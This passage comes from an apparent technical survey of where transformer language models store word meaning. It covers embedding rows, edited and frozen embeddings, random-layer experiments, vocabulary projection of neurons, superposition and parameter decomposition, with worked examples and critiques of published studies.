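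That recovery suggests that the middle layers of Llama and Gemma still held the token's identity. In a left-to-right model, a token's identity enters only at its own position, and later positions can't pass it back. Unless the token can be predicted from the earlier text, later layers can recover its identity only if the middle layers kept it in some form that is harder to read with a linear map. But these results concern only the token's identity, which a model could keep while replacing everything the row contained about its meaning.

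### The row plus the first feed-forward layer

If early layers rework the rows so heavily, the rows of E may be the wrong vectors to read as word meanings. One alternative is the "effective embedding" of GPT-2 Small, which *Copy Suppression* calculates with attention switched off. No other token can then affect the result, so one can calculate it once for every token and store it in a table with the same labels as E. Leaving aside position vectors and normalisation, the new row for token α is

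e_α + W_out f(W_in e_α)

In the earlier four-token model, the feed-forward layer turns "cat", (2, 1), into (3, 1), so its extended row is (5, 2), and the extended row for "the" is (5, 7). The cosine between the two tokens is 0 in E but 0.84 after the first feed-forward layer. Someone who read only the rows of E would conclude that the tokens had nothing in common, although every later layer would receive similar vectors for them.

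The main evidence that a real model works with the extended row comes from GPT-2 Small, where removing the original rows after this layer did no harm, but that model has a shared matrix. Llama 2 7B has separate matrices, and Busigin and Pinter found that its first feed-forward layer also matters. Removing that layer's output damaged the reconstruction of split words about as much as removing the next layer's, which lowered the cosine with the unsplit word from 0.95 to 0.78. But they didn't remove the original rows, so this doesn't show that Llama can do without them after the first layer.

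The extended table blurs the difference between embedding rows and hidden-layer weights. Its rows have labels, and we could cluster them or compare them with human ratings, but they depend on W_in and W_out as much as on E. If they matched human judgements better than the rows of E do, some of what people call a word's entry would be in the feed-forward weights.

A row that mixes the senses of "bank" could still be read fairly well as a lexical entry, since a dictionary entry also lists several senses and leaves the reader to choose. The comparison fits "northeastern" much less well, because the word is split into four unhelpful pieces. The closest thing it has to an entry is the early layers' ability to build a usable vector from those pieces, which depends on hidden-layer weights as well as on the pieces' rows. For a common word with its own token, the row probably supplies part of the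 word's meaning in a sentence, and the model combines it with the context and with whatever the feed-forward layers add.

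## Experiments that edit, freeze or isolate the embedding matrix

When a model's embedding rows and later layers are both left as trained, it is hard to tell how much of a word's meaning comes from its row and how much the later layers add. Some researchers therefore shift the rows of a trained model and see how its answers change, which can show whether the model uses the information in them. Others give a new model fixed rows and train everything else, to test whether it needs semantic structure in the rows. One can also fix the hidden layers at random values and train only the embeddings.

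### Antonym directions and human ratings

Since the 1950s, psychologists have asked people to rate words on scales between two opposites, such as kind and cruel or soft and hard. Ratings on dozens of such scales are strongly correlated, and three dimensions account for much of the variation: how good, how strong and how active something seems. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, looked for this pattern in embedding rows and then edited the rows.

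Their ratings came from a survey of 1,750 people in the United States, in which 24 people on average rated each word on each scale. They kept 28 of the scales and the 301 words that were single tokens. For each scale, they chose ten pairs of opposites. If a⁺ and a⁻ are the rows for the two words in a pair, the direction of the scale is the average, over the ten pairs, of

(a⁺ − a⁻) / ‖a⁺ − a⁻‖

A word's position on the scale is the cosine similarity between its row and this direction. The method never uses the ratings, so any agreement with them can't come from fitting.

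In Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters, these positions correlated with the ratings at 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale. The scales also correlated with one another much as they did in the survey. For example, if people who called a thing soft also tended to call it kind, the rows usually had the same association. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the correlations between scales had a 0.82 correlation with those in the survey.

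Three principal components accounted for between 40 and 55 per cent of the variance in the rows' positions on the 28 scales. If the scales were unrelated, three components would account for about 11 per cent. The first component ran from bad to good, as it did for people. The second was closer to "vibrancy" than to strength, with "plain" at one end and "spicy" at the other, and the third roughly matched activity. Part of the first component could reflect word frequency, because pleasant words tend to be more common than unpleasant ones. Kozlowski and colleagues didn't control for frequency.

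### What whitening does to the scales

In the Gemma rows, many of the scales' directions overlap, with cosines between 0.1 and 0.3. In 2023, Park, Choe and Veitch proposed reducing such overlaps by whitening the rows, so that changing one concept would affect others less. Whitening multiplies every row by the inverse square root of the rows' covariance matrix, which makes the rows vary equally in all directions.

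Whitening can undo the kind of stretching that raised a cosine from 0 to 0.8 in the earlier word2vec example. If the two coordinates are uncorrelated and the rows vary three times as much along the first as along the second, whitening shrinks the first to a third relative to the second, and the cosine returns to 0.

When Kozlowski and colleagues whitened the rows, the average correlation with human ratings fell by about 20 per cent. They conclude that the overlaps between scales are part of what the words mean, so removing them distorts the concepts. The scales also overlap in the survey, which fits this conclusion. But whitening also magnifies the directions in which the rows vary least, where much of the variation may come from random starting values or other noise. This could lower the correlations even if the overlaps carried no meaning. Whitening is an invertible linear map, so a linear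 classifier could still recover the same information, and the 20 per cent drop applies only to similarity measured by cosine.

### Shifting a row and asking about the word

To test whether a word's position on a scale affects the model's behaviour, Kozlowski and colleagues asked Gemma which of two antonyms it associated more with the word. They began the reply themselves so that the next token would be the answer, then compared the probabilities of the two antonyms. If "kind" had a probability of 0.3 and "cruel" 0.2, the word would count as 60 per cent kind. They averaged the results over all ten antonym pairs and both orders of each pair.

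They then added a vector along one scale's direction to the word's row. The vector was 35 per cent as long as the row. Preliminary tests suggested that the word kept its basic meaning at this size. Finally, they rescaled the row to its original length.

For example, suppose "winter" has the row (0, 1, 0), the direction from ugly to beautiful is (1, 0, 0) and the direction from cruel to kind is (0.3, 0, 0.95). Shifting "winter" towards beautiful gives (0.35, 1, 0), and rescaling that to length 1 gives about (0.33, 0.94, 0). The new row has a cosine of 0.94 with the old one. Its cosine with the beautiful direction rises from 0 to 0.33. Its cosine with the kind direction also rises, from 0 to 0.10, because the two directions have a cosine of about 0.30 with each other.

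The answers changed as this arithmetic suggests. When the researchers moved "winter" towards beautiful, the model also became more likely to call it kind. Across pairs of scales, the effect on the untargeted scale grew roughly in proportion to the cosine between the two directions. In the 1-billion-parameter model, this effect averaged 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs. It was smaller in the two larger models, but the relationship was still clear. Kozlowski and colleagues give no figure for the effect on the targeted scale, which would have been a useful comparison.

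This is stronger evidence than any correlation with ratings that the model uses these rows, because changing the rows changed its predictions. Gemma uses the same matrix for input and output, so editing the row for "winter" also changes the score of "winter" as an output. This complicates the interpretation, though perhaps less than expected, because it doesn't affect the comparison between "kind" and "cruel", whose rows stay the same.

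The larger difficulty is that simple copying could produce the same pattern. Attention can carry part of the edited vector from "winter" to the position where the model gives its answer. Suppose the final vector there gains λd, where d is the direction that the researchers added and λ is some positive number. The score of "kind" then rises, relative to that of "cruel", by

λ (u_kind − u_cruel) · d

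In a shared matrix, u_kind and u_cruel are the same rows that define the scale from cruel to kind, so the change is larger the more closely d aligns with that scale, as the experiment found. On this account, adding the direction to "winter" is a little like adding the word "kind" to the question. The model's output still depends on the row, but the model need not have treated winter as kinder.

Models with separate input and output matrices are a better test, because copying an input vector to the output doesn't automatically favour the matching words. Kozlowski and colleagues found similar but moderately weaker relationships in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models of up to 72 billion parameters. The larger Llama 3 models keep the two matrices separate, so direct copying can't explain the results in those models. Some layer might still convert the copied vector into one that favours the matching output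 words, but it would then be using the structure in the row.

Shifting rows in random directions would show how much of the effect comes from any disturbance to the row. For example, any shift of 35 per cent might make the model less certain about a word and push its answers towards 50 per cent. The pairs of scales that are nearly at right angles are already a partial control, since the effects there were small. But in a space of over a thousand dimensions, rows may hardly vary along a random direction, and the layers may be insensitive to it. Differences between unrelated words, such as "table" minus "Tuesday", would be a fairer control because they have the same general statistics as the antonym differences.

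The experiment shows that adding a direction to exaggerate a word's position on a scale changes the model's response to a prompt that asks about that scale. It doesn't show how much the model relies on such positions in ordinary text. To test that, one could remove a scale's direction from all the input rows, leave the output matrix unchanged and measure the loss on ordinary text. Removing random directions that account for the same amount of variance would provide the baseline.

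### Rows made from pictures of tokens

Bochkov (2025), in *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings*, trained models whose input rows were never learned, whereas erasing a direction tests a model that has already learned to use its rows. A program drew each token, such as "ing", in a standard font and resized the picture to 32 by 32 pixels. Principal component analysis then turned the 1,024 black or white values into a vector of 1,024 numbers. Each vector had length 1 and stayed fixed during training.

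These vectors contain nothing about what words mean. Tokens that look alike have similar vectors, and the vectors cluster mainly by token length, because squeezing more letters into the same square makes the picture denser. The models had between 0.2 and 0.5 billion parameters and trained on about 9 billion tokens, in English alone or English with Russian or Chinese. The largest English-Russian model had almost the same loss curve as an otherwise identical model with learned rows.

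Bochkov also claims that the picture-based models reason better, but the difference in scores on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, can't show this. The 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 22.3 per cent with frozen pictures and 11.4 per cent with learned rows. Each question has four options, so both versions did worse than the roughly 25 per cent expected from guessing. The version with learned rows scored so far below that level that it probably often failed to give a valid answer. The difference may only mean that the version with frozen pictures was better at producing an answer in the expected form.

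Two other models in the same study support this suspicion. They also had frozen picture vectors, but used a tokenizer copied from Mistral Nemo. On the 20 exam subjects for which Bochkov lists results, they scored between 4 and 16 per cent, mostly below the model with learned rows. If frozen picture vectors improved reasoning, a change of tokenizer would be unlikely to remove the benefit. The study attributes the supposed advantage to "representational interference" between form and meaning in learned rows, but there is little advantage left to explain.

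The similar loss curves are the more important result, although they come from single training runs. They show that a small model can learn to predict text about equally well without semantic structure in its input rows. The paper's conclusion that semantics is not a property of the embedding matrix goes further than this result, because training could still put meaning into the rows when it is free to change them. In Bochkov's own plots, numbers, professions and animals tend to form loose groups in the learned rows of Mistral Nemo.

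The models may also still have had learned word vectors. Bochkov describes freezing the input layer but doesn't specify whether the output matrix, U, was separate and trainable. It seems likely that it was, because reusing the fixed picture vectors for output would make it hard to give very different scores to tokens that look almost the same. If so, each token still had its own learned row in U, where training could put semantic structure. The finding would then apply only to input rows, and some of the meaning that supposedly emerged in the hidden layers might be in U.

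In a further run, Bochkov replaced the pictures of letters with random black and white pixels, and the model learned 5 to 10 times more slowly. Random pixels identify each token as reliably as pictures do, but only pictures give "nation" and "nations" similar vectors from the start. The slower learning therefore suggests that useful similarities between rows matter, which fits the argument of Bengio and colleagues that learning carries over between words with similar rows. Learned rows also start out random, but training can move related ones closer together, and a model with learned rows didn't have the same delay.

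### Rows built from bytes

Shravan built the input rows from the bytes of each token instead of its picture. For a plain English word, each letter is one byte. The fixed part of the method is a code with 4,096 places, one for each combination of 256 possible bytes and 16 positions. The code for "cat" has non-zero values in three places, which stand for "c" in first position, "a" in second and "t" in third. A learned matrix then turns the code into a vector of 768 numbers. Leaving aside a normalisation step, the row for "cat" is

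(c₁ + a₂ + t₃) / √3

where c₁ is the learned vector for "c" in first position, and so on.

Training can change c₁, but this also changes the rows for "car", "cup" and every other token that starts with "c". The model therefore has very little freedom to store the meaning of "cat" in its row. On the input side it learns 3.1 million numbers, compared with 38.6 million in an ordinary embedding matrix for the same vocabulary. Words with similar spellings get similar codes whatever they mean, so the codes for "nation" and "notion" have a cosine similarity of 0.83.

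Shravan trained the standard 124-million-parameter GPT-2 design on 2.5 billion tokens of educational web text, with three random starts for each type of row. The average final loss was 3.378 with learned rows and 3.295 with the byte code, which is 2.5 per cent lower. Perplexity was 29.3 with learned rows and 27.0 with the byte code. The difference was nearly the same for all three starts, and the byte code had the lower loss at every checkpoint Shravan compared.

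However, the two types of model also differ on the output side. The model with learned rows uses one matrix for both input and output, as GPT-2 normally does. The byte code can't serve as an output matrix, so that model has a separate one with 38.6 million learned numbers. This gives it about 3.1 million more trainable parameters than the model it beat. Its lower loss might come from the byte code, from an output matrix that no longer has to supply input vectors, or from both. The study doesn't include a model with learned input rows and a separate output matrix, which would help separate these explanations. Shravan acknowledges this and expects that the advantage would shrink in that comparison but not disappear. Results from other studies conflict on whether separate matrices improve predictions, so it is hard to judge this without running the comparison.

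The confound matters less for the question of whether a model needs to store meanings in its input rows. A model with almost no freedom to do so still predicted text at least as well as a standard GPT-2 of the same size. The result would be stronger if this model also matched one with learned input rows and a separate output matrix, which might do better than both. Shravan has also released four much larger models that use the byte code, one with 120 billion parameters, but they have other unusual components and no counterparts with learned rows.

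After training, the byte-code rows still clustered by spelling. The nearest neighbours of "nation" included "national", "cation" and "potion", and the list was almost unchanged after two layers. So these layers had not moved "nation" near words like "country" or "government", at least when it appeared without other words. The model may build meaning in later layers, or in directions that barely affect the nearest neighbours.

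The form of the rows did seem to affect predictions. Shravan tested 110 pairs of prompts, each with a correctly spelled version and a version with a typo. The byte-code model kept the same most likely next token in 61 pairs, and the model with learned rows in 52. This difference would be expected if later layers respond to similarities between rows, but it is only nine pairs, from one training run per model, and could be chance.

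### Training only the embeddings

Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, tested what the embedding rows can do when the hidden layers can't learn. They gave the attention and feed-forward layers random weights, froze them, and trained only the input embedding matrix, the output matrix and the vectors that mark each token's position. For ten-digit addition, this meant training about 104,000 of the model's 25.3 million weights.

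They used four tasks, each with a two-layer model and vectors of 1,024 numbers. In the first, the model had to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 199. Another asked for the value that had followed a given marker earlier in the input. The others were adding ten-digit numbers and checking whether a sequence of brackets was balanced. These are the median accuracies on test data over ten random starts, in per cent:

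| Task | Everything trained | Only E and U trained | Only E trained | Only U trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainders | 100 | 100 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Finding a value | 100 | 100 | 100 | 17.7 |
| Ten-digit addition | 100 | 100 | 100 | 27.3 |
| Brackets | 92.3 | 100 | 100 | 92.3 |

Here E includes the position vectors. The model solved every task with random layers and trained embeddings. The fully trained model did worse on the bracket task, which Zhong and Andreas attribute to imperfect training settings.

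The last two columns show that training E alone was enough for three of the tasks, while training U alone wasn't enough for any. When only U was trained, the input rows were random codes distinct enough to identify every token, but the layers couldn't be trained to use them. At least on simple tasks, a model can therefore work with either its rows or its layers left random, as long as the other can be trained. It fails when both are random and only U can change.

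Accuracy also depends on the model's width. With vectors of only 16 numbers, accuracy with random layers fell to 1.3 per cent on remainders and 7.5 per cent on finding a value. A wide random layer computes many arbitrary functions of its input, and some combination of them is likely to be useful. Training the rows then amounts to finding inputs for which the layers happen to compute the right answer.

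On the remainder task, the trained rows for the numbers formed circles. A circle suits this task because counting past 198 leads back to 0, just as a full turn leads back to the starting angle, so adding two numbers is like adding two angles. Earlier studies had found the same circles in models with fully trained layers. The random model's layers had learned nothing, so its circles came from the task and from what these particular random layers could turn into correct answers. The model failed when the rows lacked this structure.

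### Where random layers fall short

Zhong and Andreas also tested whether a model with random layers could memorise facts. They assigned a random value between 1 and 512 to each of 262,144 pairs of numbers and trained models with vectors of 128 numbers to reproduce the list. The fully trained model got 80.5 per cent right, while the model with random layers and trained embeddings got 4.5 per cent. This is partly because the second model had fewer trainable weights, but it also stored less per weight (0.41 bits against 2.88). The 4.5 per cent result gives little support to their claim that much of a model's knowledge can be in its input embeddings.

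The test puts embeddings at a disadvantage because every fact concerns a pair. The value for 17 and 305 is not a property of 17 alone, so it doesn't naturally belong in the row for 17. Much of the information in a dictionary is about single words, and a row could store that by itself. The result is more relevant to facts that depend on combinations, such as what "hot dog" means or who wrote a particular book. It suggests that models need trained hidden layers to store those facts efficiently.

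To test ordinary language, Zhong and Andreas used TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Their best model with random layers reached a loss of 2.64 (a perplexity of about 14), compared with 1.35 (about 4) for full training. It had about 10 million trainable weights but did only about as well as a fully trained model with 0.7 million. Given the start of a story about a boy called Max and his tower of blocks, it wrote largely grammatical sentences, though some of its output didn't form sentences, such as "Max are very bad and Max". Max was proud of his tower or hurt his knee, but the sentences didn't add up to a story.

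The experiment lacks the baseline needed to credit the embeddings with the grammar and the choice of words. A model with no hidden layers can learn which words tend to follow which, and this alone produces many plausible phrases. The random attention layers must have contributed something, since the model kept returning to Max and his tower. Zhong and Andreas also found that the variance of the rows in their random language models was concentrated in a few directions. In a four-layer model, ten directions accounted for 43 per cent of the variance, compared with 29.5 per cent in the fully trained version. Random layers apparently can't use as many distinctions between words as trained layers can, so the rows contain fewer.

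Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, used the same arrangement as a baseline when testing whether models can work out who did what to whom. For example, the model reads the question "Who took a walk?" and a sentence about a dog, and has to mark the words that answer the question. An F1 score measures how well the marked words overlap with the correct ones. All figures are averages over five random starts.

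| Hidden layers | What training on the questions changed | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Token embeddings and answer layer | 24.2 | 26.1 |
| Trained on Wikipedia text | Token embeddings and answer layer | 36.4 | 44.7 |
| Trained on Wikipedia text | Everything | 44.6 | 65.8 |

With random layers, larger models did hardly any better than small ones. Layers trained on text added between 12 and 19 points, even though they stayed fixed while the model learned to answer the questions. Trained layers help because the embedding rows alone can't distinguish "the dog bit the child" from "the child bit the dog", which contain the same tokens. To tell who bit whom, the model needs word order and layers that process it.

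We can infer less from these scores about the rows of an ordinary language model, because in the version with random layers the rows were trained only on the question-answering data, not on general text. Griffiths and Musolesi also treat that version's score as the floor for the task, so it is unclear whether the rows contributed much to the 24 to 26 points or whether a model could score that high by marking likely-looking words.

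### Rebuilding an embedding matrix inside the model

A hidden layer can convert arbitrary rows into any other rows, which helps explain why arbitrary rows can work. Suppose a vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, and each token i has a random code c_i, a vector of 1,024 numbers with length 1. The cosine between two such codes will almost never exceed about 0.2. Suppose also that a feed-forward layer has one neuron per token. Neuron i has input weights c_i, and the layer subtracts 0.5 before applying ReLU.

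When token i appears, its own neuron receives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Every other neuron receives less than zero, which ReLU turns into 0. If e_i is the row that we would like the token to have, we can give neuron i the output weights 2(e_i − c_i). The layer then adds e_i − c_i to the stream, which already contains c_i, and the result is

c_i + (e_i − c_i) = e_i

This works for any embedding matrix, ignoring normalisation and position vectors. A model with random codes and an extra layer can therefore always match one with learned rows, so semantic structure in the input rows is never strictly necessary, even when a model uses it.

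The structure has moved to W_out, whose columns contain the same information as the old rows, minus the codes. Each of these columns belongs to a neuron that responds to exactly one token, so one could label and cluster the columns just like embedding rows. Someone who looked only at E would find random numbers and might conclude that the model stored no word meanings.

This layer is too large for real models. A feed-forward layer in a model of this width typically has 4,096 neurons, not 65,536, so several tokens have to share each neuron and the conversion has to be spread over more than one layer. The conversion is unnecessary when the rows are already useful, and training can make them useful by adjusting each one directly. The need for this conversion may explain why Bochkov's model learned so slowly from random pixels. The pictures and Shravan's byte codes are similar for tokens with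 related spellings, which helps, and both models seem to have learned the rest in their later layers or output matrices without much loss.

A finished model may also depend on the meaning in its rows even if the same design could work without it. Replacing Gemma's input rows with Bochkov's picture vectors would almost certainly ruin its predictions, because Gemma's layers have adapted to the rows they were trained with. This would happen even if the original rows were only arbitrary codes, so the failure alone wouldn't show that Gemma uses their semantic structure. The shifts along antonym scales are better evidence, since they leave the token recognisable and change the answers in a predictable direction. They suggest that models use some of the meaning in their rows, although the same kind of model could have learned to store it elsewhere.

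## Reading hidden-layer weights

A layer with one neuron per token could reproduce an embedding matrix, and its output weights would be as easy to read as the matrix. Ordinary neurons have no assigned token, and reordering them along with their weights doesn't change the layer's output. But a neuron's input weights and output weights each contain d numbers, like a row of E or U, so researchers can take the dot product of either set with each token's row and see which tokens score highest. They can also run text through the model and label a neuron by the passages that activate it. Both methods work well enough to show that people can read some hidden weights, but finding out how far to trust a reading takes more work.

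### A neuron as a list of tokens

When a neuron has the value m, its layer adds m times its output weights v to the residual stream. If that contribution reached the unembedding matrix unchanged, the scores (ignoring normalisation) would be

U(x + mv) = Ux + m·Uv

Uv contains one number for each token, u_ν · v, which doesn't depend on the text. Researchers rank the tokens by these numbers, a method called vocabulary projection.

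In the earlier four-token model, neuron 3 has the output weights (1, 1). If the model also uses E as its output matrix, the projection is:

| Token | Row of U | Product with (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (2, 1) | 3 |
| dog | (2, 0) | 2 |
| the | (−1, 2) | 1 |
| of | (0, −1) | −1 |

Neuron 3 responds only to "the", with a value of 5, so it adds 15 to the score for "cat", adds 10 to the score for "dog", and subtracts 5 from the score for "of". One could call it a neuron that predicts animals after "the". Rotating the whole model wouldn't change these numbers, because v becomes Qv, U becomes UQᵀ, and UQᵀQv = Uv.

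Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, tested whether such lists match the words that follow in real text. They used a 16-layer model with 65,536 neurons, trained on Wikipedia. For each neuron, they found the sentence opening that activated it most strongly and checked whether the next word was at the top of the neuron's list. This almost never happened in the first ten layers, but the rate rose to as much as 3.5 per cent from layer 11 upwards.

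A word drawn at random from the vocabulary would match 0.0004 per cent of the time, but this baseline is too easy to beat, since always guessing "the" would do far better. A fairer baseline would compare each neuron's list with the text that activates a different neuron. Still, some of the matches are hard to explain by common words alone. One neuron had "part" at the top of its list, and 92 per cent of the 50 texts that activated it most continued with "part", as in "owing in large part".

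Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, studied whether the lists make sense to people. Graduate students looked at the top 30 tokens for ten neurons per layer, in the same Wikipedia model and in GPT-2, and marked any pattern that covered at least four tokens. They did the same for random vectors. These are the shares of tokens that fitted a pattern:

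| | Wikipedia model | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons' output weights | 55.1% | 37% |
| Random vectors | 22.7% | 16% |

One GPT-2 neuron's list included "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers" and "sushi". Many tokens fitted no pattern, though Geva and colleagues think the annotators missed some patterns because they saw the tokens without context and some patterns needed specialist knowledge.

They also used the lists to change the model's behaviour. They picked ten GPT-2 neurons whose lists contained words like "safe" and "thank", and fixed the neurons' values at 3. On 1,225 prompts chosen because they tend to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic completions fell from 58.5 to 30.8 per cent, while perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3. Ten neurons chosen by an automatic toxicity score reduced the share only to 52.7 per cent, so the choice of neurons mattered. Ten random neurons would have been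 another useful control, because any large disturbance might make the text less toxic just by making it less fluent.

### When later layers change the result

Vocabulary projection correctly describes a neuron's direct effect on the scores, apart from normalisation. But later layers also receive what the neuron adds, and their response can outweigh the direct effect. Suppose neuron 3 has the value 1 and adds (1, 1) to the stream. A later neuron with input weights (1, 1) and output weights (−1, −1) receives 2 from this and adds (−2, −2). The two contributions sum to (−1, −1), which lowers the score of "cat" and raises that of "of", the opposite of what someone would predict from neuron 3's list alone.

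The method therefore works best if all layers use the same directions of the stream for the same tokens. Geva and colleagues called this assumption naive in their 2020 study, and the lack of matches in the first ten layers suggests that it often fails there. But annotators in the 2022 study found patterns at every depth. Both results can be right, because a neuron's list can have a clear theme without predicting the next word. For example, an early neuron with a list of drinks might signal to later layers that the text has mentioned a drink, but have little effect on whether the model writes "tea" next.

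One could fit a separate linear map for each layer before applying U, as the tuned lens does for whole stream vectors. This relaxes the assumption, but the map can add structure of its own to the lists.

### Why random vectors give coherent lists

Even random vectors produce some coherent lists, because related tokens tend to have similar rows in U. If v points in a random direction, the correlation between u_α · v and u_β · v equals the cosine similarity of the two rows. So if the rows for "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" have a cosine similarity of 0.8 and one is near the top of the list, the other probably will be too. An investigator may then attribute a theme to the neuron when it came from U.

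The comparison with random vectors shows that this can't explain everything. In GPT-2, annotators assigned 24.9 per cent of the tokens in real neurons' lists to semantic patterns, but only 4 per cent of those in the random lists. In the Wikipedia model, all the patterns in the random lists were groups of names, which make up much of its vocabulary.

The random vectors were still a fairly weak control. They matched the mean and standard deviation of the real weights, but real output weights may also be concentrated in a few directions of the stream, perhaps the same ones in which U is most organised. Summing many neurons' output weights with random signs would give vectors that keep this concentration but don't belong to any single neuron. The models that Zhong and Andreas trained with frozen random layers would also be a good control, because any theme in a neuron's list must come from the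 output matrix.

### Attention matrices as tables of token pairs

Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended vocabulary projection to a model's other weights. A neuron's input weights give a list of tokens that excite it, which for neuron 3 would have "the" at the top. An attention head gives a table of token pairs instead. The head multiplies the vector at an attended position by a value matrix and then by an output matrix. If N is the product of the two,

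u_ν · N e_α

estimates how much the score of ν rises when the head attends to α. The query and key matrices give a similar table of which tokens attend to which.

Each table for GPT-2 has about 2.5 billion entries, so Dar and colleagues looked at the 50 pairs with the highest values. They found heads whose pairs involved gender, geography, spelling or parts of speech, but they chose these heads by hand from the 384 in GPT-2 Medium. They also took their example neurons only from those whose input and output lists shared at least 15 of their top 100 tokens. Two random lists of that length would share 0.2 tokens on average, so an overlap of 15 is unlikely to be chance, but only about 5 per cent of neurons reached it.

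Dar and colleagues compared two BERT models trained from different random starting weights, a test that depends much less on anyone's judgement of whether words share a theme. They measured how well the weights in each layer of one model correlated with those in each layer of the other. The raw weights showed no sensible pattern, as one would expect if each model has its own arbitrary coordinates. When the researchers first multiplied the weights by each model's own embedding matrix, layers with the same number tended to match. This projection therefore recovers something that both models learned. It could be something simple, such as how strongly each layer favours common tokens, since the comparison averages over all the vectors in a layer and doesn't pair individual neurons.

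They also trained the top three layers of a small GPT-2 to classify film reviews and projected the changes in the weights. Words like "amazing", "masterpiece" and "incompetence" appeared in the projections of neurons' input weights and of the query, key and value matrices, but not in those of the weights that write to the stream. This is probably because training moves a neuron's input weights along the vectors the layer receives, and those vectors came from reviews full of such words.

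In the same year, Millidge and Black applied singular value decomposition to GPT-2's weight matrices before projecting them. This method writes a matrix as

N = Σ σ_k a_k b_kᵀ

where the b_k are at right angles to one another, and so are the a_k. The matrix turns the input b_k into σ_k a_k, so each pair of vectors gives one list of tokens for the input and one for the output. Millidge and Black reported that many of the leading vectors had lists with a clear theme, mostly on the evidence of lists that they inspected. The method suits attention heads particularly well, because mixing the rows of the query and key matrices leaves their product unchanged, and so also its singular vectors, apart from their signs. The requirement of right angles is harder to justify, since nothing forces a model to keep related ideas such as "royal" and "rich" at right angles.

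### Labels from the texts that excite a neuron

Researchers can also label a neuron by the texts that activate it. In their 2020 study, Geva and colleagues ran every sentence of the Wikipedia model's training text through the model and kept the 25 sentence openings that gave each neuron its highest values. Graduate students then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for each of the 160 neurons they examined, and between 65 and 80 per cent of the openings fitted a pattern.

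In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were superficial, such as ending with the word "substitutes". Semantic patterns became more common from layer 10 upwards. For example, a neuron in the top layer responded to texts about television programmes that had no wording in common. Removing the last word of a text also affected neurons in the upper layers less, which supports the annotators' labels with evidence that doesn't depend on human judgement.

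This method avoids the problem of shared coordinates, because the neuron receives the vectors it was trained with. But the label describes only the extremes of the neuron's activity. Typically, between 10 and 50 per cent of a layer's neurons were on. The training text has over 100 million tokens, so an average neuron must be on at more than 10 million positions, but its label comes from 25 of them. The label also depends on the texts chosen, whereas an embedding row keeps its label whatever the corpus. A neuron named after television programmes might get another name if the corpus contained only medical articles.

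### Several unrelated patterns in one neuron

The annotators found 3.6 patterns per neuron on average. One neuron responded to texts ending in "press", whether they were about players who had to press a button or remarks made to the press. This is a mild case of a wider problem, which is that many neurons are hard to name because they respond to more than one thing. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for finding and changing the parts of a model that matter for a behaviour, attributes this problem to superposition. In superposition, a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction that involves several neurons.

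Suppose a layer has two neurons but the model needs to register three things: ships, weekdays and French words. Training could settle on these values:

| What the text contains | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ships | 1 | 0 |
| Weekdays | 0 | 1 |
| French words | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Later layers can still distinguish the three concepts. Neuron 1 minus neuron 2 is positive only for ships, and the sum of both minus 1 is positive only for French words. But a passage about ships that sail on Mondays gives both neurons the value 1, so the sum wrongly indicates French. If such passages are rare, the model can represent a third concept with few errors.

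Someone who reads the weights one neuron at a time would find that neuron 1 is active for ships and for French words, and might give up on interpreting it. They also couldn't find a single neuron for French, because that concept uses both neurons. Embedding rows mix meanings too, as the row for "bank" does, but a model always uses the whole row, and only when the text contains that token. A neuron is just as definite a unit of computation, but it need not correspond to any one thing in the text.

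One response is to look for directions in the activations using a sparse autoencoder, a separate small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of directions, using only a few for each text. Arora and colleagues used the same idea to look for the senses of "tie" in word vectors. However, the directions belong to the autoencoder, so they don't directly describe how the model's own weights do the computation. It is also unclear how much easier they are to interpret than neurons. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that the feed-forward layer's own units are almost as easy to interpret.

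### Splitting the weights into other parts

Parameter decomposition instead divides the model's own weights into more meaningful parts. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced a first version and tested it on toy models. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) judged that version impractical because it needed too much computing power and was too sensitive to its settings. Their replacement could handle slightly larger models. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) then applied a third version to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, about half as many parameters as the smallest GPT-2.

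The method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts, plus a remainder that makes the sum exact:

W = Σ a_c b_cᵀ + remainder

For an input x, part c computes b_c · x and contributes that multiple of a_c. Reading W_in one neuron at a time is a special case, in which b_c is the neuron's input weights and a_c is 1 for that neuron and 0 for the others. Singular value decomposition is another, in which the a_c vectors are at right angles to each other, as are the b_c vectors. Parameter decomposition doesn't require right angles, and it allows more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, so it could give ships, weekdays and French words a part each.

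A matrix can be written as such a sum in infinitely many ways, and training has to find a useful one. For each text, training estimates which parts matter. Removing the others, wholly or partly and in any combination, should then leave the model's output unchanged. Training also favours sums that need few parts for any one text.

The 2025 version removed parts at random, while the 2026 version searches for the combination whose removal does the most damage. This helps when, for example, two parts exactly cancel each other out. Removing both changes nothing, so they look unnecessary, but removing only one changes the output. A search for the worst case will find this, whereas random trials can miss rare combinations of many parts.

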